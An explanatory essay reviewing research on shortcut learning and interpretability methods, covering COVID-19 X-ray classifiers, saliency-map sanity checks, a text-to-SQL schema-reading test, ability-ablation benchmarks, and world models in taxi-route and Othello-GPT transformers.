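Early in the pandemic, several teams reported neural networks that could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained networks in the same way to see what the networks learned. The figures below come from the preprint, and *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the paper in 2021.

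They built their first dataset in the usual way, combining 112,120 radiographs from a single American hospital, all negative for COVID-19, with 408 from scientific papers and websites, of which 312 were positive. The second was meant to be fairer, because all its images came from the region of Valencia in Spain. It had 96,270 negative radiographs from one hospital and 1,596 positive ones from several hospitals.

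DeGrave and colleagues measured performance by the AUC, the probability that a network gives a randomly chosen positive image a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Training data | AUC on new images from the same dataset | AUC on the other dataset |
|---|---|---|
| First dataset | 0.992 | 0.76 |
| Second dataset | 0.995 | 0.70 |

When tested on outside data, the networks trained on the first dataset lost about half of their advantage over guessing, and those trained on the supposedly fairer dataset lost about 60 per cent.

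The behavioural test showed that something was wrong, but not why. Perhaps the published images showed unusually clear disease, while many Valencia patients had tested positive in a laboratory without visible signs in their lungs. To check, the team counted Valencia images as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. Networks trained with these labels reached an AUC of 0.74 on outside data, hardly better than 0.70. Simpler models did not close the gap either.

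The team then made attribution maps using expected gradients, a method that adds up the gradient as a reference image changes gradually into the actual one, and averages the result over many reference images. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted arrows, the edges of the image, the diaphragm and the letters that mark the left or right side of the body. The style of these letters differed between the sources of the positive and negative images.

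A second method supported the same conclusion. The team trained generative networks to make negative radiographs look positive and positive ones look negative. These networks changed the opacity of the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but they often changed the letters and the image borders too.

To test the effect of the letters, DeGrave and colleagues swapped them between a positive and a negative radiograph. In the negative image, the predicted log odds of COVID-19 rose from −13.86 to −0.01, or from a probability of about one in a million to about 50 per cent. In the positive image, the log odds fell from 10.00 to 4.37, still a probability of about 99 per cent. The letters had a very large effect on the prediction but did not determine it alone. Moving a negative patient's shoulders to the top corners, where they tended to be in positive images, also raised the predicted probability,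 though it stayed below 1 per cent.

Pasting anything into an image might disturb a network, so the team compared each swap of letters with swaps of 1,000 random patches of the same size. According to the paper's p-values, none of the random swaps lowered the positive image's score more than the letters did, and only four raised the negative image's score more. The horse study had no such control, although the neural network's steady answer partly served as one.

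These edits confirm that the networks used the letters, but results for individual images don't show how much of the overall performance came from shortcuts. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of it came from signs of disease, because about half disappeared on outside data and shortcuts probably explain some of the rest. That is plausible, but they didn't directly measure how much of the rest came from shortcuts.

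The problem appeared in more than one training run. Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays* reports that the team built and audited hundreds of models, because randomness in training can make the same recipe produce different results. In an article by the university's Allen School (2021), DeGrave judged that clinical use of such models was probably rare or nonexistent.

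### Why a fresh test set would have missed both faults

Developers normally test a classifier on images kept out of the training data. This exposes a model that has memorised its training images, but not one that relies on a misleading pattern found in both sets. *Current cancer driver variant predictors learn to recognize driver genes*, a paper on a similar fault in genetics, distinguishes this problem from overfitting because the pattern raises the score on both training and test data. The source tag was in about a fifth of the horse photographs in both parts of the benchmark, and new photographs from the same source would presumably have had it too.

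The X-ray data were an extreme case. Imagine a program that knows nothing about lungs and only recognises which archive a radiograph came from. In the first dataset, all 312 positive images came from the smaller archive, and so did just 96 of the 112,216 negative ones. The program would tie on those 96 and rank every other negative image correctly, for an AUC of

$$1 - \frac{1}{2}\times\frac{96}{112{,}216} \approx 0.9996$$

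In the second dataset, where every positive image came from one archive and every negative image from the other, it would score exactly 1. Both figures are higher than the trained networks' scores. A larger test set from the same archives would have given a more precise estimate of the AUC, but it could not have shown whether a network was detecting disease or the source archive.

Outside data can also fail to expose a shortcut if the shortcut works there too. DeGrave and colleagues trained networks to predict a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam, and these networks had AUCs of about 0.95 or higher even on the other dataset. If more men than women had COVID-19 at both hospitals, a network could do better than chance at both by using sex as a clue.

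The Fisher vector classifier had a similar weakness with boats, which it recognised mostly by the water beneath them. It labelled a shipwreck on land as an aeroplane. But most photographs of boats show water, whatever the source of the photographs, so the classifier might well have got another good score on a new collection.

### Maps that ignore the model

Both studies are open to the objection that source tags and letters on radiographs have sharp edges, so a map that only traced edges would highlight them whatever the classifier was using. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) found in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that some popular methods produce maps much like those of a simple edge detector, which uses no model.

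They proposed two tests. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working down to the input. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that describes the network should change. In the second, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network on them. It memorised the shuffled labels, with over 95 per cent accuracy on the training images, but did no better than guessing on new ones. Its maps should therefore differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

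Plain gradients and GradCAM, a method that uses the gradient at a late layer, passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values as it works back through the network, failed, and so did a version of GradCAM that includes it. In the weight test, their maps stayed the same however much of the network the researchers randomised.

After randomisation, the maps from integrated gradients and from the product of gradient and input still showed the outline of a bird, although their pattern of positive and negative values no longer resembled the original. The outline remained largely because both methods multiply by the input. In a picture of a white digit on a black background, the background pixels are 0, so their product with any gradient is 0, and the map outlines the digit even if the gradients are meaningless.

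These mixed results matter for both studies. Expected gradients extends integrated gradients. Adebayo and colleagues note that one variant of relevance propagation is equivalent to gradient times input in some simple neural networks, though a Fisher vector classifier isn't such a network. DeGrave and colleagues checked their own maps by replacing the 10 per cent of pixels with the highest map values in 100 radiographs that the network had classed as negative. This changed the output more than replacing random pixels did.

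The edits are a better answer to the objection. If the horse maps had only traced edges, removing the tag would not have changed the classifier's answer. The researchers used the map to form hypotheses, so a misleading map would have wasted an afternoon but not led them to a false conclusion. However, researchers edit what the map highlights, so they don't test shortcuts that the map misses.

The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out that passing the randomisation test is also only a minimum requirement. A program that turned a network's weights into a pattern of random dots would pass. Researchers still use the test on newer models. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to an image classifier based on the transformer, the design behind most language models, and reports that the maps changed considerably when the weights were random.

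### Shortcuts in later work

Shortcuts remain a problem in medical imaging. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* names them as a major reason why a systematic review found a lack of clinically usable radiology models a year into the pandemic. It adds that the problem isn't confined to COVID-19 or to particular network designs, and that more data doesn't necessarily help. It proposes software that checks radiographs before anyone trains a model on them. *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models*, a review, lists hospital identifiers and scanner properties among the cues that medical models have used. It also reports shortcuts in language models. Researchers have deliberately planted one in a model that writes database queries.

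Some shortcuts are not confined to one part of the image. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes classifiers that each test a dataset for one irrelevant property. If such a classifier can separate positive from negative radiographs, the property is available as a shortcut. The classifiers for sharpness and contrast could do this in COVIDx, an open dataset that computer scientists assembled, but not in three datasets that medical professionals curated. Sharpness and contrast can affect every pixel, so an attribution map would probably not show that a network was using them. Even a map concentrated on the lungs, where a radiologist would look, could come from a network that was responding to how sharp the lungs were.

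## A text-to-SQL model that scored well without reading the database schema

The horse classifier and the X-ray networks learned their shortcuts by accident, and researchers had to identify them afterwards. In *Beyond Accuracy: Introducing a Symbolic-Mechanistic Approach to Interpretable Evaluation*, Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) created a shortcut on purpose, so they knew in advance what a test should find. They trained two copies of a small language model to write queries in SQL, the standard language for databases. One copy could look up the names it needed in the database schema, while the other had to guess them. They then compared how well accuracy and a mechanistic test distinguished the two copies.

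### The same model with and without a schema

A database schema lists the tables in a database and the columns in each table. The model is supposed to find the names in the schema that match the user's words. In one example, the user asks for the "url" from the "safekeeping copy". The schema has a `backup` table with a `website` column, so the correct query is `SELECT website FROM backup`.

The examples come from a dataset that Harrasse, Quirke and colleagues (2025), in *TinySQL*, generated with a program. The program picks a table name from a list of 200 and columns from a pool of 300, then puts the request into one of 50 sentence templates. Both copies started as TinyStories-33M, a model with 33 million parameters that had seen only short stories and no SQL. They trained on the same requests and queries, but only one copy saw the schemas. Habibi and colleagues tested each copy with and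 without a schema in the prompt:

| Schema in training | Schema in test | Whole query correct | Table and column names correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 72.1% | 93.5% |
| No | Yes | 10.4% | 83.6% |
| Yes | No | 0.0% | 40.4% |
| Yes | Yes | 94.0% | 99.1% |

The copy that never saw a schema got 93.5 per cent of the names right, against 99.1 per cent for the other copy. The difference is larger for whole queries because errors in individual names add up. If a query had five names and the errors were independent, these rates would give about 71 and 96 per cent of queries fully correct, close to the reported 72.1 and 94.0.

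Habibi and colleagues write that the synonyms make it impossible to produce correct SQL from the request alone. Their own result of 72.1 per cent contradicts this. According to Harrasse and colleagues, the program that generated the dataset replaces only 80 per cent of table names and 50 per cent of column names with synonyms, so about half of the column names appear word for word in the request. For the rest, a model can learn a small dictionary in which "url" usually means `website`. The same program generated the test examples, so the dictionary works on them too.

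The 93.5 per cent therefore accurately measures how often this copy finds the right names in databases of this kind, but it would be wrong to conclude that the copy can read a schema. It would presumably fail on a database with column names from outside the pool.

### Three rules for a schema-reading circuit

The mechanistic test uses 100 pairs of prompts. The prompts in each pair differ only in one word of the schema. Suppose a column is called `price` in the clean prompt and `cost` in the corrupted one. A model that reads the schema should favour "price" for the clean prompt and "cost" for the corrupted one.

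Habibi and colleagues measure this preference with logits, the scores that a model gives to possible next tokens before it turns them into probabilities. For a prompt $x$, the preference is

$$d(x) = \ell_{\text{correct}}(x) - \ell_{\text{incorrect}}(x)$$

where "correct" always means the word in the clean schema. The effect of changing the schema word in pair $i$ is

$$\Delta_i = d(x_i^{\text{clean}}) - d(x_i^{\text{corr}})$$

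In an invented example, $d$ is 2.0 on the clean prompt and −1.0 on the corrupted one, which makes $\Delta_i$ 3.0. The first rule, R1, requires the answer to depend on the schema word, meaning $|\Delta_i| \geq 0.4$, so this example passes.

The second rule, R2, uses activation patching. The researchers run the corrupted prompt again, but at the position of the schema word they insert the activation from the clean run. They do this at one layer $L$ at a time and record how far the preference moves:

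$$\text{shift}_i(L) = d(\text{patched at } L) - d(x_i^{\text{corr}})$$

An example passes if patching at least one layer shifts $d$ by at least 90 per cent of $\Delta_i$ in the right direction. If $\Delta_i$ is 3.0 and a patch at one layer raises $d$ from −1.0 to 1.8, the shift is 2.8, or 93 per cent of $\Delta_i$, so the example passes.

The third rule, R3, tests whether the model reuses the same pathway across examples. The researchers find the layer that most often achieves a high recovery across all the examples, and an example passes only if that layer recovers at least 90 per cent of the effect in that example. Each rule also requires passing the previous one, so an example that passes R3 has passed all three.

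The team changed the schema word in five ways, with 20 pairs for each. These are the shares that passed all three rules:

| Change to the schema word | Example | Trained with schema | Trained without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym, both column names in training | price, cost | 55% | 25% |
| Synonym, neither a column name | mouse, rat | 80% | 45% |
| Unrelated, both column names | price, brand | 75% | 70% |
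| Unrelated, neither a column name | mouse, car | 95% | 85% |
| Unrelated, one column name | price, rat | 75% | 70% |
| All 100 pairs | | 76% | 59% |

The mechanistic test separates the copies better than name accuracy does, but less well than accuracy on whole queries. The copies' pass rates on the test are 17 points apart, while their name accuracies are about 5 points apart and their whole-query accuracies are 21.9 points apart. Habibi and colleagues conclude that the test separates the copies better than accuracy does, but they base this on name accuracy.

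The 17-point difference is also uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 4 to 30 points if we treat the two sets of 100 results as separate samples. Most of the difference comes from the synonyms, where the schema-trained copy passed 27 of 40 pairs and the other copy passed 14. With unrelated words, the schema-trained copy passed 49 of 60 and the other copy passed 45.

The paper's effect sizes are inconsistent. The text gives the average difference in $\Delta$ between the copies as 1.23 logits, and as 2.35 for pairs that mix a column name with an unrelated word. The table gives 0.93 and 0.77. The table's overall figure is the average of its five categories, so one wrong entry doesn't explain the discrepancy. The text and the table may come from different runs. Both put the schema-trained copy ahead, but the size of its lead is unclear.

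### Why the copy without the ability passed so often

A copy that had never seen a schema in training passed a test for schema reading on 59 per cent of examples. This is partly because of the thresholds. A change of 0.4 logits would only move a model from an even split between two words to a 60 to 40 split, so a model can meet R1 without changing its answer. The schema-blind copy's average $\Delta$ was 0.65, with a confidence interval from 0.39 to 0.90. A model trained on stories has probably learned that words are more likely to appear again once they have appeared, and this alone would make it respond to a word in the schema. R1 also uses the absolute value of $\Delta_i$, so a change in the wrong direction counts.

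R2 may be even easier to pass. The two prompts differ only at the schema word, which is where the researchers insert the clean activation. If "layer 0" means the vector that enters the first layer, the patch turns the corrupted prompt back into the clean one. Recovery is then complete whatever the model does with the schema, and R2 and R3 add almost nothing to R1. If it means the vector that leaves the first layer, later positions may already have picked up information from the corrupted word, so R2 and R3 do test something. Even then, an early patch at the only altered word can restore most of the effect in a model with no special schema-reading circuit.

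As evidence of such a circuit, Habibi and colleagues report that layers 0 to 2 accounted for 89 per cent of the passing examples in the schema-trained copy, while the other copy's most-used layer accounted for 34 per cent. These figures can't be compared, because the first is a total for three layers and the second is for only one. The number of layers is also in doubt. Harrasse and colleagues describe the model as having two, but if 11 per cent of the examples fell outside layers 0 to 2, there must be at least four. In a four-layer model, the first three layers would account for 75 per cent of the examples even if the examples were spread evenly.

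The pass rates give the evidential value of a single example. The likelihood ratio for a pass is

$$\frac{0.76}{0.59} = 1.29$$

If the probability that a model can read schemas starts at 50 per cent, a pass raises it to 56 per cent and a failure lowers it to 37 per cent. Synonyms of real column names make a more informative test, with a ratio of 2.2, though this is based on 11 passes against 5.

Results that are weak individually can be strong evidence together. If these rates held for every model with and without the ability, and the examples were independent, 76 passes in 100 would favour the ability by about 600 to 1, while 68 would favour neither side. But each rate comes from a single trained model. If schema-blind models ranged from 50 to 75 per cent depending on the random start of their training, a new model's score of 76 would be much weaker evidence, and testing it on more prompts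 wouldn't help. Habibi and colleagues tried other thresholds and found the schema-trained copy ahead by 10 to 20 points at each one. This shows that the ranking of these two copies is stable, but not what a third model would score. They acknowledge that the thresholds need calibrating on tasks whose true mechanism is known.

### The behavioural test in the accuracy table

The schema-blind copy's fault is visible in the paper's accuracy table, although the abstract calls it "a failure invisible to accuracy metrics". Adding a schema to the prompt raised the share of queries the schema-trained copy got right from 0.0 to 94.0 per cent, and lowered the schema-blind copy's share from 72.1 to 10.4 per cent. A model that can read schemas should not get worse when given one. This behavioural comparison separates the copies far more clearly than the figures of 76 and 59 per cent, and it needs no access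 to the models' internals.

The drop may also have occurred because the copy trained without a schema was unfamiliar with prompts that included one. The unfamiliar format might cause the same failure even in a model that could read schemas. A cleaner behavioural test would keep the format, change only the column name, and check whether the new name appears in the query. The researchers could use each of the 100 pairs for this test if they let the model write out its answer.

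Harrasse and colleagues had already used such a test on an earlier version of the task, in which the request and the schema used identical names. They changed names in only the request or only the schema and found that the model took table names from the schema but copied column names from the request. They added the synonyms to block this shortcut, but the schema-blind copy learned which names the synonyms stood for.

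Patching, the mechanistic test, can indicate where in the network the schema word has its effect, which these behavioural tests can't. But changing the schema and looking at the query is a simpler and, on these results, more reliable way to check whether a model reads the schema at all.

### How often a test passes a model that lacks the ability

Habibi and colleagues found their test's weakness only because they had a copy of the model that lacked the ability. Without that copy for comparison, the schema-trained copy's 76 per cent would have looked like good evidence. Researchers can't interpret a pass on a mechanistic test until they know the test's false-pass rate, meaning how often models without the mechanism pass it.

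*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes a general way to estimate it. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found parts of its brain that appeared to respond to the people's emotions, because the researchers had run many comparisons without correcting for chance. The paper recommends running every interpretability method on null models, which have the same design as the real one but lack the mechanism in question. If $T$ measures how well the method's explanation fits, and there are $B$ null models, the p-value is

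$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \text{number of null models with } T \geq T_{\text{observed}}}{B + 1}$$

In one experiment, researchers trained probes on the activations of BERT, an older language model, to predict whether a film review was positive or negative. The probes did much better than chance at every layer. The researchers then randomized BERT's weights 100 times and trained probes on each version. The real model's probes were not significantly better than those on the random versions at any layer, although the later layers came closer to significance. Presumably, the words of a review leave traces in the activations even when the weights are random, and a probe can learn from those traces. When the probes predicted parts of speech instead, those on the real model's middle layers did beat those on the random versions.

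By the same formula, the smallest possible p-value for the text-to-SQL result is 1/2 if the schema-blind copy is the only null model. Twenty schema-blind copies with different random starts would make a value below 0.05 possible, and training twenty models of this size takes little compute. These copies are also better null models than networks with random weights, because they have learned everything about the task except how to use a schema. Comparing the original model with random-weight networks would only test whether training mattered at all, like the randomisation tests that Adebayo and colleagues applied to attribution maps.

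Causal tests can have very high false-pass rates too. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) studies interchange interventions, a form of patching that checks whether a network follows a proposed algorithm. Researchers learn an alignment map, a function that translates the network's activations into the algorithm's variables. They then swap one variable between two runs and check whether the network's output matches the algorithm's prediction. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of swaps for which it does.

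When Sutter and colleagues allowed the map to be any reversible function, however complicated, they reached 100 per cent on language models with random weights. The task was to identify which of two people in a sentence receives something, which the untrained models couldn't do. The team also proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, such a map can match any network to any algorithm. The map itself performs the computation that researchers credit to the network. Restricting the map to linear functions avoids this result, but researchers must then assume that the network stores information linearly. Habibi and colleagues transferred whole activations without learning a map, so their false passes must have another cause.

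### Removing named abilities from a model

The text-to-SQL study tests one model for one ability. It cites a more ambitious project, *Benchmark Profiling* (Kim, Shim and colleagues, 2025), as mechanistic evidence that benchmarks often don't test the skills they are said to test. Kim, Shim and colleagues tried to measure how much ten public benchmarks depend on each of ten abilities, such as deductive reasoning and recall of facts.

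They took the abilities from a theory of human intelligence and had OpenAI's o4-mini write 2,000 multiple-choice questions for each. Ten volunteers, all postgraduates or early-career researchers, looked at samples and picked the intended ability in 92.2 per cent of cases. The team then used the questions to find the weights that matter for each ability. If $L$ is the model's error on the questions for ability $a$, the importance of weight $\theta_j$ is

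$$I_j^a \approx \left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_j}\,\theta_j\right|$$

This estimates how much the error would change if the weight were set to zero. The researchers set the top 1.024 per cent of weights to zero, considering only those in the MLP blocks, the parts of each layer that process each token separately. The model's accuracy on GSM8K's word problems stayed above 73 per cent, compared with 77 per cent before the change. When they included the attention weights as well, accuracy fell to about 10 per cent and the model's text became repetitive.

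For each benchmark $b$ they calculated an Ability Impact Score, the share of the model's advantage over guessing that disappeared:

$$\text{AIS}_b^a = \frac{P_b(\text{original}) - P_b(\text{ablated})}{P_b(\text{original}) - P_b(\text{chance})}$$

These are some of the results for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The second column gives the ability closest to what the benchmark's name suggests.

| Benchmark | Ability suggested by the name | Ability with the highest score |
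|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Quantitative reasoning, 0.060 | Long-term knowledge, 0.091 |
| LogiQA | Deductive reasoning, 0.019 | Commonsense and temporal reasoning, both 0.033 |
| CommonsenseQA | Commonsense reasoning, 0.026 | Inductive reasoning, 0.064 |
| Natural Questions Open | Long-term knowledge, 0.086 | Spatial reasoning, 0.094 |

Kim and colleagues conclude that each benchmark draws on a mixture of abilities, and that its name is a poor guide to the mixture. But the table also fits the less interesting explanation that the ablation didn't remove the intended ability. It is odd for a commonsense benchmark to depend less on commonsense than on spatial reasoning (0.056), or for general-knowledge questions to depend most on spatial reasoning. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes such imprecision as a common weakness of causal methods,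 whose interventions often affect several behaviours at once. Also, o4-mini wrote all ten sets of questions in the same multiple-choice format, so some of the "ability" weights may be ones that the model needs for answering o4-mini's questions.

Zeroing about 1 per cent of a model's most sensitive weights would probably lower its score on any benchmark. On MBPP, a programming benchmark, the ten scores all lie between 0.09 and 0.13, which looks more like general damage than ten separate abilities. Removing the same number of weights chosen at random, or chosen for their importance to unrelated text, would test this, but Kim and colleagues report no such control. Another test would be whether removing the deductive weights hurts performance on the deductive questions more than on the other nine sets, just as Campbell and Fiske required a measure of thirst to distinguish it from hunger.

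Some of the paper's numbers are also hard to reconcile. Removing the weights for recalling details from a passage lowered accuracy on Natural Questions Open from 17.9 to 12.0 per cent. By the paper's formula, that drop gives a score of 0.33, but its table lists 0.09. The paper also reports that removing some abilities improved LogiQA by 1 to 2 percentage points, but the largest improvement in the table is a score of −0.0098, which on a four-choice test is a gain of at most 0.74 points.

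Kim and colleagues repeated the analysis on Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B and compared the models' profiles. The average similarity was 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1, and they took values above 0.5 as a sign of broad agreement. Like the ablations, the similarity scale needs a null model. Two models with evenly spaced scores for the ten abilities, ranked in exactly opposite orders, would also have a similarity of 0.64 under the normalisation that the paper describes and with base-2 logarithms.

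## Street maps and Othello boards inside sequence models

The text-to-SQL experiment had a known answer because the researchers had trained one copy of the model without schemas. Street maps and board games also provide known answers, since a researcher can look up every street and compute every position. Researchers use them to study whether a model trained only to continue sequences has acquired a world model, an internal version of whatever produced the sequences.

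In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. A behavioural test and a probe both suggested that the models had learned the streets, but most of the models failed when a ride included a few detours.

### Directions for taxi rides

The team represented Manhattan as a graph of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 street segments, and took start and end points from real taxi rides. Each training sequence named an origin and a destination, then listed the compass directions to follow between them. The training data included no map. One model was trained on 2.9 million shortest routes, another on routes that were shortest after the team randomly altered the street lengths to imitate traffic, and a third on 91 million random walks. All three used the design of GPT-2, a 2019 language model,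 and had at most 1.5 billion parameters.

When given pairs of origin and destination that were not in its training data, the shortest-path model produced the shortest possible route 97 per cent of the time.

Vafa and colleagues then applied two tests that earlier researchers had used to look for world models. The next-token test is a behavioural measure of how often the model's most probable next turn is legal, meaning that the intersection has a street in that direction. The shortest-path model's score rounded to 1.00. The current-state probe is a linear probe that predicts the taxi's current intersection from the last layer's activations. It was right 91 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for a probe on a transformer with random weights.

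### Why a single next step reveals so little

A finite automaton is a system with a limited number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. In a taxi ride, the state is the current intersection and the destination, and each turn either leads to another state or is illegal. A model has recovered the automaton if, after any legal sequence, it accepts exactly the continuations that the automaton allows. Vafa and colleagues prove that a model with perfect next-token predictions has recovered the automaton, but nearly perfect predictions guarantee much less.

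They illustrate this with a version of Connect-4 in which players drop discs into seven columns until the grid is full. A move is illegal only if its column is full. A model that ignores the game and gives each column a probability of one seventh has no information about the board. But if the grid has 1,000 rows, columns are rarely full, so the model's moves are legal in more than 99 per cent of positions.

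Longer sequences reveal the fault. On a grid with six rows, two positions might differ only in column 3, which holds two discs in one position and three in the other. If no column is full, every next move is legal in both. But column 3 has room for four more discs in the first position and only three in the second, so it takes a sequence of four moves to tell the positions apart. The Myhill–Nerode theorem, from the 1950s, guarantees that a distinguishing sequence exists for any two different states of an automaton without redundant states, but the sequence may be long. Similarly, many intersections in Manhattan allow the same turns, so a model can choose a legal turn without distinguishing one intersection from another.

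### Compression and distinction

Vafa and colleagues based two measures on this theorem. One of them, sequence compression, tests whether a model treats two routes to the same state alike. If two taxis reach the same intersection by different streets and have the same destination, the same routes are open to both. The team sampled 30 continuations from the model after one route and checked whether the model also accepted them after the other, meaning that it gave every turn a probability above 0.01. If the model rejected any continuation, the pair scored 0. Compression precision is the average score across pairs.

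Sequence distinction tests whether a model separates two different states, $q_1$ and $q_2$. Let $A$ be the set of continuations that are legal from $q_1$ but not from $q_2$, and let $B$ contain the members of $A$ that stop at the step where the difference first appears. Let $A_m$ and $B_m$ be the corresponding sets for the model, based on what it accepts after one sequence that leads to $q_1$ and another that leads to $q_2$. Then

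$$\text{recall} = \frac{|B \cap A_m|}{|B|}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{|B_m \cap A|}{|B_m|}$$

Recall is the share of real differences that the model reproduces, and precision is the share of the model's differences that are real. The Connect-4 model that accepts every move in every position has an empty $A_m$, so its recall is 0.

| Training routes | Next-token test | Current-state probe | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
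|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest paths with altered lengths | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The shortest-path model's low distinction scores are partly misleading. Even with a perfect map, a model that had learned to give only shortest routes would assign tiny probabilities to legal but roundabout ones, which would lower its recall. The compression test avoids this problem because the shortest route from an intersection to a destination is normally the same however the taxi got there. The compression score of 0.10 is therefore the most informative figure for this model.

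This result doesn't mean that 90 per cent of the model's continuations were wrong, because a pair of routes had to pass all 30 checks. If each continuation had an independent 5 per cent chance of rejection, only 21 per cent of pairs would pass. The team also generated the two routes as random walks, keeping only those in which the model assigned every turn a probability of at least 1 per cent. Such routes may have been unfamiliar to a model trained on shortest paths. That explanation doesn't apply to the random-walk model, which scored 1.00 on compression when the team checked only the next turn but 0.50 when they checked complete continuations.

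### What detours revealed

To see whether the fault mattered in use, the team replaced some of each model's turns with other legal turns, chosen at random, while making sure that a route to the destination remained. These are the shares of rides that stayed legal and reached the destination:

| Chance of replacing each turn | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
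| Random walks | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.74 |

A single detour was probably enough to make most of the shortest-path model's rides fail. Its training routes averaged about 38 turns. If the test routes were about as long, a 1 per cent chance of a detour at each turn would have put at least one detour into 32 per cent of them, which is close to the 31 per cent that failed.

The model was trained on shortest routes, which contain no detours, so these rides were also unlike anything in its training data. That could explain its errors, just as unfamiliar input could explain the schema-blind SQL model's errors when it was first given a schema. But a driver with a street map can plan a new route after a wrong turn, so the claim that the model had such a map implies that it could too.

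The team also tried to draw each model's map from 6,400 of its routes. Their program kept the real intersections and added false streets only when a route required one. For the random-walk model, the map had streets that left an intersection in one direction but led in another, and streets that would need overpasses to cross others. As a control, the team added random errors to correct routes, matching the share of routes the model got wrong. These routes produced a map much closer to the real one, so occasional random errors in using an accurate map don't explain the model's mistakes.

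The next-token test checked predictions one turn ahead, and the current-state probe checked where the taxi was at that moment. One used the model's outputs and the other its activations, but neither examined longer continuations, so their agreement came from a shared assumption. The test that revealed the fault was also behavioural and needed only the model's output probabilities, but it succeeded because it checked further ahead.

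The results are consistent with the probe's findings. The probe identified the intersection from the shortest-path model's activations in 91 per cent of cases. But a model can encode its location without encoding how the streets connect, so the probe's success doesn't establish that the model has a coherent map.

The results also don't show that transformers are unable to learn maps, since the random-walk model did much better. It was larger than the shortest-path model and had about 39 times as much training text. But the model trained on altered street lengths was as large as the random-walk model and had 14 times as much text as the shortest-path model, and it still scored only 0.05 on compression. So the variety of the random walks probably mattered more than size.

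Vafa and colleagues found a similar gap in general language models, using puzzles about how to seat three people. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a complete description, but scored 0.21 on the compression test, which used different descriptions that left the same seating arrangements possible. The paper's text gives 0.40 as the upper limit on compression scores for all the models, but its table lists 0.53 for Qwen 1.5 with 110 billion parameters. Much stronger models have since replaced all of these.

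### A board inside Othello-GPT

Othello is a two-player game on a board of 64 squares. A player places a disc to enclose a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. Whether a move is legal depends on the colours of the discs on the board, and a list of past moves doesn't show these directly.

In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, only on lists of moves. They trained one version on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on about 112,000 tournament games. The version trained on random games chose an illegal move 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent for an untrained network. To rule out memorisation, the team trained another copy on games that omitted one of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate was 0.02 per cent.

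They trained probes to read whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong on at least 20 per cent of squares, not much better than the figure of about 27 per cent for a network with random weights. Nonlinear probes, which were small neural networks, were wrong on only 1.7 per cent at the best layer. With random weights, their error rate was about 25 per cent, so the probes alone do not explain the low error rate on the trained network.

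To find out whether Othello-GPT used this information, Li and colleagues altered the activations until the probe read a different board. If $x$ is the activation and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the mismatch between the probe's reading and the desired board $B'$, each step is

$$x' = x - \alpha\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(p(x), B')}{\partial x}$$

where $p$ is the probe and $\alpha$ sets the step size. They changed one square at a time, in several successive layers, and compared the model's top moves with the legal moves on $B'$. Without the intervention, the model's moves had an average of 2.68 errors when scored against the altered board. The intervention reduced this to 0.12. It worked equally well on boards that can't occur in a real game, where errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

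The experiment used the probe to choose how to change the activations, then checked the resulting moves against the rules of Othello, which don't depend on the probe. If the probe had found only a correlation that the model doesn't use, these changes would probably not have produced the right moves. The experiment therefore adds causal evidence to the probe's evidence that the model represents the board, at least for changes to single squares.

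### Mine and theirs

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that linear probes can read the board from Othello-GPT if they use the right labels. The model records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. A linear probe using the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty" was right on up to 99.6 per cent of squares, compared with only 75 per cent using "black", "white" and "empty". Earlier linear probes had used the colour labels, and their failure had suggested that the model stored the board in a complicated form.

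The difference comes from a multiplication. For an occupied square, let $m$ be 1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 otherwise. Let $t$ be 1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. The colour is then

$$c = m\,t$$

with 1 for black and −1 for white. A linear probe can add $m$ and $t$ but can't multiply them. The same activation means "black" on one turn and "white" on the next, so a single linear rule for black fails even when the ownership of every disc is easy to read.

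Nanda and colleagues could then change a disc's owner by adding one vector to the activations at each layer. This was much simpler than the older gradient method and left about as few errors, 0.10 on average. They could also erase a disc, with 0.02 errors. The earlier linear probes had read black and white poorly because of the choice of labels, and their errors had led researchers to a false conclusion about how the model stores the board.

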